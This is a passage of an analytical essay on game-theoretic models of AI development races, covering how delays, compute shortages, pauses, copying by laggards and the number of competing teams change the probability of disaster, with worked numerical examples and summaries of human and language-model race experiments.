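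In Tan's model, waiting makes the AI safer because q rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Waiting also lowers I/q, the value at which players want to go first, because a safer AI is more likely to deliver the prize. If a delay raises q from 50 to 75 percent in the example, the lower limit of the suicide region falls from 20 to 13.3 and the upper limit from 120 to 46.7, which makes the region much narrower.

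Whether the delay helps depends on how much the AI is worth. At a value of 60, the players would have deployed anyway, and the delay turns an expected loss of 30 into an expected gain of 10 for whoever goes first. At a value of 15, neither player wanted to go first before the delay, but both do after it, with a 25 percent chance of disaster and an expected loss of about 24 even for the winner. Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and does not solve for the best date to deploy, so the model cannot show how long players would wait if they expected their AI to keep getting safer.

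## When the delay comes from scarce or expensive computing power

A chip shortage slows every team, but it also leaves each team with less compute for safety. Whether the resulting AI is safer depends on how much the shortage sets back safety research compared with capability research, and on how the teams divide their remaining compute.

### Buying performance and safety with the same chips

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this division. Each team decides how much compute to buy at the market price and how to split it between performance and safety. The results are:

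performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

Odds of 9, or nine to one, mean a 90 percent probability that the team's system causes no disaster. A and B are a team's productivity at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how strongly results respond to compute. If β is 0.5, for example, a team needs four times the compute to double its performance. These exponents are unrelated to the α and β in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which describe profits. The last exponent, θ (theta), measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

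A team's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a team that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times out of three. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster can also harm every team beyond the loss of the prize, and every team pays for its compute whether it wins or not. In the main version of the model, any team can cause the disaster. If two teams each have 9-to-1 odds of building a safe system, the chance of disaster is 19 percent, because both systems have to be safe. In a second version, only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

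### When expensive compute makes AI safer

Jensen and colleagues find that if the teams are identical, a higher price for everyone makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (Their introduction words this condition the other way round, but their formal claim and its explanation agree with the algebra.)

The reason is easiest to see if the teams keep dividing their compute in the same proportions. Multiply both kinds of compute by a factor c. The extra or missing safety compute multiplies the odds of safety by c^α. Performance changes by a factor of c^β, which divides the odds by c^(βθ). Overall, the odds change by a factor of

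c^(α − βθ).

If βθ is greater than α, the exponent is negative, so having less compute raises the odds of a safe outcome. The teams are less able to make their systems safe, but the systems are also weaker, which has a larger effect on the odds.

Suppose a shortage halves every team's compute, and α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, the odds of safety are multiplied by 0.5^(0.5 − 1), a rise of about 41 percent. If θ is 0.5, they are multiplied by 0.5^(0.5 − 0.25), a fall of about 16 percent. If θ is 1, they stay the same.

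The teams would not keep the same split, however. Take two teams that lose only the prize in a disaster. If a team increases its safety compute by 1 percent, its expected winnings rise by α/(1 + s) percent, where s is its odds of safety. The same increase in performance compute raises its chance of winning by β/2 percent but lowers its chance of being safe by βθ/(1 + s) percent. A team does best when its spending on each is proportional to these gains, which gives

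performance compute / safety compute = (β/α) × [(1 + s)/2 − θ].

When a team's system becomes safer, this ratio rises. Further safety work would prevent fewer disasters, so the team moves compute into performance. The same risk compensation follows other improvements in safety.

Jensen and colleagues do not publish figures for this response, but the figures can be calculated from their equations. The table shows two teams that each start with odds of 9, before and after their compute is halved.

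| θ | Change in odds, same split | Probability of disaster, same split | Probability of disaster, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | 22% | 21% |
| 1 | None | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | +41% | 14% | 16% |

At a θ of 2, the teams cut safety from 25 to 20 percent of their compute, which cancels about half of the improvement in the odds. At a θ of 0.5, they raise it from 18 to 20 percent, which offsets part of the decline in the odds. In both cases the shortage still changes the risk in the direction the simpler calculation predicts. Doubling the price and letting the teams choose how much compute to buy gives the same probabilities to the nearest percentage point.

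The full model has no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues found its equilibria numerically. Their program starts with a guess, then repeatedly works out each team's best reply to the others until no team wants to change. They tested each claim on many combinations of parameters and call the claims robust observations, not strict mathematical results. The cutoff itself can be confirmed by algebra. When θ equals α/β, the odds of safety depend only on how a team splits its compute, and the best split depends only on the odds, so neither the price nor the amount of compute affects either.

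A price rise that hits every team equally also has different effects from one that spares a favoured team. Jensen and colleagues find that giving one team cheap enough compute can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller discount often makes disaster more likely.

### What θ means and how large it might be

If a team doubles its system's performance without doing more safety work, the odds of safety fall by 29 percent when θ is 0.5, by half when θ is 1, and by three quarters when θ is 2. A negative θ would mean that better systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest this could happen where customers will buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

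There is little evidence on which of these values is realistic for advanced AI. The closest evidence Jensen and colleagues offer is a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, which found that training language models to be helpful and training them to be harmless scaled similarly with model size. Jensen and colleagues present this as a case in which cheaper compute might improve safety. But harmlessness in that paper mostly meant declining bad requests, which is very different from keeping a system from escaping human control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that danger rises steeply with capability. In its scenario, without any safety research, running the final system of the takeoff would be about 1,200 times as dangerous per month as running the first. That figure is a judgement built into the scenario, and the scenario's capability scale does not convert into θ.

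There is more evidence about β, which matters because a low β raises the cutoff. If α is 0.5 and β is only 0.25, θ has to exceed 2 before a shortage improves safety. If teams can keep improving their systems without much compute, a shortage reduces their performance only a little but still harms their safety work.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests a low β for one part of AI progress, the invention of better algorithms. It catalogues past innovations, checks how many could have been developed under various limits on computing power, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute a larger role because its model assumes that researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms. It estimates that, if compute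 grows more slowly, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The four-year delay is more informative than the dates, because the dates extend a trend that has since sped up and the forecast excludes a takeoff driven by software alone.

These two papers do not necessarily conflict, because a team might invent algorithms with modest resources and still need far more chips to turn them into a stronger system. But neither paper measures how compute affects safety research, so even a precise value of β would not determine whether a shortage raises or lowers the risk.

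### Why the number of firms matters

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the effect of scarce resources also depends on how many firms are racing. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

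Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, so a shortage always delays it. Whether the shortage raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. The firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below that number and negative above it. They race even when it is negative, as in Tan's suicide region, because staying out would not protect them from a disaster caused by another firm.

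According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources can lower the risk from AGI when few firms compete, because developers use them for safety as well as speed. A shortage therefore makes AGI more dangerous when there are few firms and less dangerous when there are many.

An invented race with similar ingredients shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is x². A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster costs every firm 1. A firm that put everything into speed would have a 0.5 chance per year of finishing, and the discount rate is 5 percent. When the race ends, the average payoff to each of n firms is

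(1 − x²)/n − x².

With two firms, each puts about 35 percent of its resources into speed. The risk of disaster is 12.0 percent, and the average payoff at the end is 0.32. With ten firms, the share rises to 43 percent and the risk to 18.3 percent, and the average payoff is −0.10. A firm that withdrew from the ten-firm race would expect to lose about 0.18, more than it expects to lose by racing. The critical number in this example is five firms, where the average payoff is zero.

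If a shortage halves every firm's resources, the two-firm race takes 5.6 years on average instead of 2.9. Both firms expect to gain when the race ends, so the delay makes staying in it less valuable. As in the patent races, winning immediately is then worth more by comparison, so the firms put a larger share of their resources into speed, and the risk rises to 12.6 percent. In the ten-firm race, the firms expect a loss when it ends, so the delay makes staying in the race less bad. They become slightly less eager to win immediately, and the risk falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

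The effects are small because discounting matters little over a few years. Other assumptions could make them larger and move the critical number well away from five. The AI industry could be on either side of that number. Leaders who warn of disaster while racing may believe that AGI has a negative expected value for their own companies, as the model allows, or they may expect to make it safe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the same total resources among more firms raises the risk. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda therefore sees a case for limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. A general chip shortage would instead leave each firm in a small market with fewer resources, unless it also drove some of them out.

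### When customers lose the compute instead

Both of these models include only two uses for compute, but AI companies also use it to serve customers and can cut back there too. In Gan's takeoff model, customers get 45 percent of the compute at full speed.

Halving every team's compute would delay the end of the takeoff from month 18 to month 22.1 if each team kept its usual shares. The delay is only about four months because research speed depends on the square root of compute and compute keeps growing in the meantime.

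But racing teams in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers, so they would try to restore their research to its old level, which was half of their original compute. If their compute were halved, that would take everything they had left. With 5 percent of the remainder reserved for safety, they could use 95 percent of it for research, which brings the end of the takeoff back to about month 18.3. A shortage of up to 47 percent would not delay the AI or change the risk of disaster, because customers would bear the whole loss.

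This result follows from Gan's equations, although Gan does not analyse a shortage. It overstates how well real companies could protect their research, because they need income from customers. The unchanged risk also depends on the model's assumption that safety research produces knowledge according to its share of compute, rather than the amount it uses. If half as many chips produced less safety knowledge, a shortage could slow safety research while capability research continued at full speed.

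### Chips that pile up during a pause

A deliberate pause can leave teams with much more compute than a shortage of the same length, because factories keep making chips during the pause. One proposal from the AI Futures Project could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers during a pause. Those chips would be available for research as soon as it ended.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. It therefore quadruples in a year, and the square-root rule means that research capacity doubles. If capacity starts at 1, it reaches 2^(t/12) after t months. Adding it up over an 18-month takeoff gives

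(12/ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 17.3 × 1.83 = 31.7.

The takeoff thus needs as much research as the starting compute could do in 31.7 months. (AI also speeds up the research as it improves, but this help depends only on the level of capability, so it is the same at each stage however the work is timed.)

After a 12-month pause with growing compute, capacity starts at 2 instead of 1. The time needed, T, then solves

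2 × 17.3 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 31.7.

This gives 2^(T/12) = 1.91, so T is 11.2 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports the same figure for a full-speed programme that starts after a 12-month pause, and 6.5 months for one that starts after a 24-month pause. If compute is frozen during the pause, capacity is still 1 when research resumes, so the takeoff lasts 18 months as before.

A real shortage might cut off new chips while research continued on existing ones. Capacity would then stay at 1 for a year, and the teams would complete 12 of the 31.7 months of work in that time. The remaining 19.7 months of work would take another 13.1 months once growth resumed.

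The table compares these cases. The probabilities of disaster come from applying Gan's hazard formulas to each one, assuming that safety research continues at its usual rate and that teams put half their compute into capability research whenever it is allowed.

| What happens in the first 12 months | Takeoff ends | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | Month 18 | 75% |
| Compute stops growing, research continues | Month 25.1 | 63% |
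| Research stops, compute keeps growing | Month 23.2 | 52% |
| Research and compute growth both stop | Month 30 | 40% |

The chips that pile up during a pause raise the probability of disaster afterward from 40 to 52 percent. They let the teams make up nearly seven of the 12 lost months, so safety researchers gain only about five months before the most dangerous system arrives. These figures leave out risk compensation, which would probably make the teams race faster, as it does after the freeze with fixed compute.

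Compute may not grow as fast as Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, while Gan assumes fourfold growth. Epoch AI's figure appears to measure the stock in dollars, so computing power probably grew faster as chips improved. Even if it grew only 2.2-fold a year, a 12-month pause would still shorten an 18-month takeoff to about 13 months. Epoch AI also expects each tenfold increase in a project's scale to add about a year to the time it takes to build, which would reduce the number of chips that pile up during a pause.

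The comparison between frozen and growing compute reverses if safety research produces no useful knowledge. A pause then helps only through the compute that accumulates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with compute still growing, would lower the probability of disaster by 4.7 percentage points, because the teams would later pass through the dangerous levels of capability faster. With compute frozen, the same pause would raise the probability slightly, as a freeze that also stops safety research does. Even with growing compute, a pause that began after month 12.8 would add more danger during the wait than it removed afterwards.

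This benefit from rushing depends on the assumption that step hazard is the same for fast and slow gains. If fast gains are more dangerous, the accumulated compute could make the pause harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended.

The extra chips could instead make the pause more useful. After a year of growth in computing power, a team needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to develop AI at the original pace. It could use the rest for safety or customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a 12-month pause in which the idle research compute goes to safety, followed by development at the original pace. The probability of disaster falls from 75 to 15 percent, even though safety returns to its usual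 5 percent share after the pause. But a team racing for the prize would have little reason to spend 18 months on work it could finish in 11, so this plan needs a rule that limits development speed after the pause.

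## When the delay changes the gap between leader and follower

A freeze stops every team's research, but weaker teams may keep copying the leader. If they do, even a delay of the same length for every team narrows the capability gap and changes the race that follows.

### Copying during a freeze

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through copying, which Gan calls diffusion:

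follower's progress per month = own research + 0.106 × capability gap

Copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, but slows as the gap closes because less is left to copy. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up if only the leader stops.

Gan's equation also covers a freeze in which both countries stop research while the follower goes on copying, though Gan does not analyse this case. The gap then shrinks by about a tenth each month but never closes completely. Half of it remains after six and a half months and 28 percent after a year, since e^(−0.106 × 12) is 0.28.

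In the racing-to-the-precipice model with public capabilities, the top team's safety is the gap divided by enmity, s = Δ/e. The earlier example had a gap of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, so the top team chose a safety level of 0.5. A 12-month freeze with copying reduces the gap to 0.07 and safety to 0.14, which raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 86 percent. A two-year freeze would reduce safety to 0.04. Longer freezes are therefore worse in this model when copying is included, although a freeze of any length was neutral without it.

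Teams that know nobody's capability would respond in the same way. If every follower closes 72 percent of its distance to the leader, every gap between teams shrinks to 28 percent of its former size, just as in a proportional setback. Five such teams with an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2 would cut their safety from 0.4 to 0.11.

### Whether copying needs the missing chips

These results assume that the freeze doesn't interfere with copying. In Gan's own version of a mutual pause, both countries also stop adopting methods that would raise their capability, so the gap stays fixed. A chip shortage could have a similar effect, because a follower can learn about a rival's training method without new chips but may need them to use it. If copying depends entirely on the missing chips, the gap stays at 0.25 and safety at 0.5. If the shortage halves the rate of copying, 53 percent of the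 gap remains after a year, and safety falls to 0.26.

The rate of 10.6 percent is also uncertain, because Gan chose it to make the model reproduce a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgements from the AI Futures Project. In a simpler version with constant speeds, Gan keeps the catch-up time at 12 months and varies the lead. If the lead is eight months, copying supplies 58 percent of the follower's progress, and a year of copying alone would leave 42 percent of the gap. If the lead is four months, those figures are 94 percent and 6 percent.

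The chips that accumulate during a pause can also shorten the leader's lead, measured in months, even if the capability gap stays the same, because the follower can close that gap faster with more chips. Gan calculates that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year pause and to 5.7 after a two-year pause.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the top team has a lead of 3 months, full safety takes 12 months and enmity is 0.5. It uses Gan's assumption that a year of chip production doubles research capacity, which roughly halves any lead measured in months.

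| What continues during a 12-month freeze | Lead afterwards | Capability gap | Top team's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither copying nor chip production | 3 months | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chip production | 1.5 months | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Copying | 0.8 months | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.4 months | 0.035 | 0.07 |

If the new chips also sped up safety work, full safety would take less than 12 months, and chip production would do less harm than the table shows.

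Copying also changes the effect of a slowdown. Gan shows that, at steady speeds, the gap settles where copying exactly offsets the leader's advantage in research:

gap = (leader's speed − speed of follower's own research) / copying rate

If both countries' research slows to half speed but copying does not, the gap between them eventually halves. The leader also takes twice as long to cover a given distance, so its lead in months ends up where it started. In the earlier half-speed example, which had no copying, the lead doubled from 3 to 6 months, and the top team could choose full safety if its safety work had not slowed down. With copying, the lead may lengthen for a while, but it then returns to 3 months and safety returns to 0.5.

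How much damage a narrower gap does depends on how much luck affects who wins. The top team in the example is certain to lose if it falls behind, so its safety depends heavily on the gap. In the contest from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each extra month of lead multiplies a team's odds by only about 1.08. Finishing a month sooner raises a team's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points if it leads its only rival by six months and by 1.9 points if the two are level, so eliminating a six-month lead would hardly change the incentive to hurry.

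### The laggard's gamble

A smaller gap can make a race safer. In the model by Stafford and colleagues described earlier, a state that is behind may take more risks than it would if it caught up.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, where 3 is full mastery, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. A state at level 1 can deploy only the level-1 version, which it barely understands. A state at level 2 understands that version better and can also deploy the more powerful level-2 version, which it barely understands. Catching up therefore allows a laggard to deploy the same capability with less risk.

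Before it catches up, the laggard has to decide whether to gamble or to wait, which gives the leader more time to win. Gambling gives the laggard some chance of winning, but it might cause a disaster that hurts both states. Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard gambles if enmity and the chance that a level-1 version has a decisive effect are both high enough. They prove this for certain ranges of the other parameters, and their numerical results suggest that it holds more widely.

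One of their parameter sets shows how large the effect can be. The newest version a state can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster each time the state deploys it, and a version one level below has a 1 percent chance. If a level-1 version has a 13 percent chance of ending the race, by victory or disaster, a laggard that deploys it as its newest version has a 2 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard catches up before deploying it, the same version gives it a 12 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, provided that its rival doesn't end the race before then.

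With an enmity below about 0.86, the laggard does not accept the poor odds, and waits. Above that, losing is almost as bad for it as a disaster, so it gambles. At an enmity of 0.9, the total probability that the race ends in disaster is about 44 percent while one state is behind and 7 percent once the two are level. (These totals are calculated here from the model's rules.)

The risk-compensation example, with an enmity of 0.3, gives the opposite result. At an 18 percent risk per attempt, the total risk is about 9 percent while one state is behind, because only the leader deploys, and it deploys the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both states deploy their most powerful version, and the total risk rises to about 19 percent.

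A freeze during which the laggard can copy the leader could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the states are and how far behind the laggard was. Stafford and colleagues add that a laggard usually gives up if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, and the overall risk is then often at its lowest. The laggard becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. A short freeze could therefore bring a distant laggard close enough to start cutting corners, though a longer one could narrow the gap enough to make it careful.

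The safer outcome also requires the laggard to learn how to control the system it copies. In this model, knowledge brings both capability and an understanding of the risks. A laggard that obtained a rival's system without learning this would be more capable but no safer. That is closer to the racing-to-the-precipice model, where a team that catches up gains only a better chance of winning.

Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that outsiders should widen or narrow a gap between great powers. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model lower enmity never increases the risk.

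### When self-interest favours pausing

The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues concerns a government's choice between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing, with none. A state that pauses can still win, because pausing in the formal model means developing with maximum safety. Four quantities determine what the two states do:

- the capability gap, Δ
- technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), which makes the outcome depend less on the gap
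- the winner's advantage, W, which works like enmity, since a state that loses safely receives 1 − W
- the cost of a catastrophe, C, measured against a safe win worth 1

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A mutual pause is an equilibrium if the laggard has no reason to break it, which requires

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

A mutual race is an equilibrium if the leader would rather race than let a racing laggard overtake it, which requires

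C < (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

A narrower gap lowers P, which makes the laggard more willing to join a pause because it now has a fair chance of winning without cutting corners. But it also makes the leader less willing to pause alone, since the leader has more to fear from a racing rival.

The table applies these conditions to the gaps before and after the 12-month freeze with copying. The values of W and σ come from Roussel and colleagues' charts.

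| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Capability gap | Mutual pause is an equilibrium if C is at least | Mutual race is an equilibrium if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.07 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

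In the first two rows, if a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), the leader pauses and the laggard races before the freeze. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The laggard wins 27 percent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is about 4 percent. After the freeze, the states are in what the paper calls the Trust world, where each does what it expects the other to do. The risk is zero if both pause and 15 percent if both race.

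The narrower gap has a clearer effect at other values of C. If C is 2, the freeze leaves racing as the only equilibrium, and the risk rises from 4 to 15 percent. If C is 4, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium before the freeze, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. After the freeze, a mutual race is also an equilibrium.

Doubling the uncertainty (σ) makes pausing easier because cutting corners improves a state's odds by less. With σ = 0.2 and C = 2, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium after the freeze. A smaller winner's advantage (W) also makes pausing easier. At C = 2, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 makes a mutual pause possible after the freeze.

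A delay could also change C, the cost that governments perceive in losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. If concern grew enough during a freeze to raise C from 2 to 3, a mutual pause would become possible at the narrower gap. But the prediction depends on the value of C, and polls and letters are only evidence that people are worried, not a measure of whether a government puts C at 2, 3 or 10.

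The model also covers only a single decision, with no passage of time. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a version with several moves, states would pause until further safety gains were worth less than getting ahead of the rival. A freeze that used up the easy safety gains could then leave both states more willing to race.

### How people play when they are behind

The models differ on how followers behave, and experiments can test some of their assumptions. Neither of the two AI race experiments described here included a delay, but both recorded how players' choices varied with their position.

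*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, describes an experiment that recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 completed it, and the main analysis covers 338. They played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round, each player chose SAFE, which moved the company forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

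A player who won or tied could lose all their own earnings if they had chosen UNSAFE during the game. The probability of losing them was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted they would choose it less often at 90 percent. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing early results, players chose it 64 percent of the time. A separate test of each player's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

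The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. A player's odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had chosen UNSAFE, controlling for the player's own last move and position. The evidence that players who are behind choose UNSAFE more often is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen SAFE, each additional step behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of choosing UNSAFE, but this was statistically significant only in the version of the analysis that also accounted for the player's first move, and then barely. When a player had just chosen UNSAFE and the opponent had chosen SAFE, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose UNSAFE again. A simpler analysis that ignored these combinations of previous moves found no clear link between being behind and choosing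 UNSAFE.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the patterns as associations, not causes. A player's position partly results from that player's earlier choices, so the data cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the habits that put the player there.

The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose UNSAFE that real developers might not have. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take the higher payment for UNSAFE at almost no risk. But in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a trailing player that gambles may cause a disaster that hurts it too.

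If the association between being behind and choosing UNSAFE were causal, followers who narrowed the gap by copying the leader during a freeze would become somewhat more careful. After a round in which both players chose SAFE, a follower with a 50 percent chance of choosing UNSAFE would have about a 43 percent chance if they were one step closer to the leader. Testing this directly would require interrupting some races for several rounds, moving the trailing player closer in half of them, and comparing the choices afterwards.

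### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compares how people and language models played the same game, using 340 human sequences of play and 60 from each of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was closest to the human average, at 54 percent.

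Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE in 20 percent of its decisions when it was in the lead or tied for it, and in 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose UNSAFE 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with its position. It chose UNSAFE 84 percent of the time in the lead and 87 percent in last place.

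The reversal may be weak evidence of how the model reacts to being ahead. UNSAFE moves are faster, so a player that often chooses them is more likely to lead. Pham and colleagues did not assign positions at random, so they could not rule out this explanation.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than position. In the models that received a full range of descriptions, the rate of UNSAFE choices rose by between 51 and 98 percentage points as the description went from very cautious to very willing to take risks. A simulated delay might therefore change the models' behaviour because the prompt had to describe it, even if the delay left every incentive the same.

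It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. If a model loses track of its position, its choices cannot show how a change in the gap would affect a competitor that knows its own.

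## When the delay changes the number of teams or their enmity

During a delay, some teams may leave the race, or the teams' enmity may fall, meaning that they care less about losing to one another. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, either change usually makes the winner safer. If nobody's capability is known, each of the n teams, with enmity e, chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), so halving either the number of teams or their enmity doubles safety, up to a maximum of 1.

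With fewer teams, each is more likely to win without cutting its precautions, so it has more to lose by cutting them. Less enmity reduces what a team gains by taking a win from a rival.

The table applies the risk formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to a capability range of 2.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
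|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The last column averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. Once the teams know one another's capabilities, the effect of a team leaving depends on which one it is. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.25 and 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. The gap between the top two is 0.25, so the top team's safety is 0.5. If the weakest team drops out, the top team's safety stays the same, but if the second team drops out, the gap grows to 0.7 and the top team can take full precautions.

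### When losing teams makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then raise the risk if the capability range is small, but lower it if the range is large. The figures below are for an enmity of 0.5.

| Capability range | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 72% |
| 3 | 8% | 17% |
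| 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Any given team is less careful in the five-team race, where it takes full precautions only if its capability is at least 3, compared with 1.5 in the two-team race. But the strongest team wins, so the race is dangerous only if every team is below that level. When the range is 6, two teams both fall below 1.5 with a probability of 1 in 16, while five teams all fall below 3 with a probability of 1 in 32. When all the teams fall below the level, the strongest of five also tends to be closer to it than the stronger of two, so the average risk is 1 in 6 with five teams and 1 in 3 with two. Multiplying the two probabilities for each race gives the figures in the last row.

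At this enmity, the risk is the same with two teams as with five, about 5 percent, when the range is about 3.8. Going from five teams to two therefore makes the race more dangerous only if it was already fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues thought deliberately dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not remember each other's capabilities.

### Whether each team brings its own danger

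In the precipice model, a team's carelessness matters only if it wins. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every team uses its technology and that the most reckless team determines the risk of catastrophe. With more rivals, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to win a team the prize, but it exposes the team to the same catastrophe. Polborn concludes that a race between two teams is the most dangerous. Adding teams makes the race safer, and a single team would be safer still. This result relies on the assumption that a team values avoiding a catastrophe at least as much as winning.

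In one of Polborn's examples, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and a slightly more powerful technology greatly improves a team's odds. His formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two teams and 32 percent with five. However, the formula only ensures that no team would gain from a small increase in recklessness, and with five teams, a team would gain from a larger one. Polborn's full equilibrium condition gives 38 percent for five teams and 34 percent for ten, so extra teams still lower the risk, but by less.

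These are the safest equilibria. Every team being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too, because one careful team cannot lower a risk that the others create.

The team that values winning most determines how reckless the others are. If one of the other four teams left the five-team race, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 38 to 39 percent. If the team that values winning most left, and the next team valued winning half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 25 percent.

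In the main version of Gan's model, the total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of teams, and each team causes an equal share. With more teams, each team takes less of the hazard into account and has more rivals to take the prize from. This raises the racing hurdle, which is the cut in hazard a team would need to accept another month of delay. In the second version, each team adds a fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of the total in the three-team race.

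| Teams | Hurdle, fixed total hazard | Probability of disaster | Hurdle, fixed hazard per team | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% a month | 53% | 7.5% a month | about 55% |
| Three | 8.3% a month | 75% | 8.3% a month | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% a month | 81% | 8.0% a month | about 83% |

With a fixed total hazard, losing one of three teams reduces the risk because the other two cut the share of their compute used for capability research from 50 to 11 percent, according to Gan. With a fixed hazard per team, the paper's formulas imply that they cut it only to about 34 percent, but there is one fewer source of danger. In this second version, the hurdle is highest with three teams, so adding a fourth slows each team but still raises the total risk.

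The difference matters more after the 12-month freeze described earlier. Another month of delay was then worth at most about 3.3 percent, which is below the hurdle even for two teams, so losing one of the three teams would not slow the others. The probability of disaster would stay at 46 percent if total hazard is fixed, but fall to about 34 percent if each team adds its own hazard.

### Dividing the same resources among more teams

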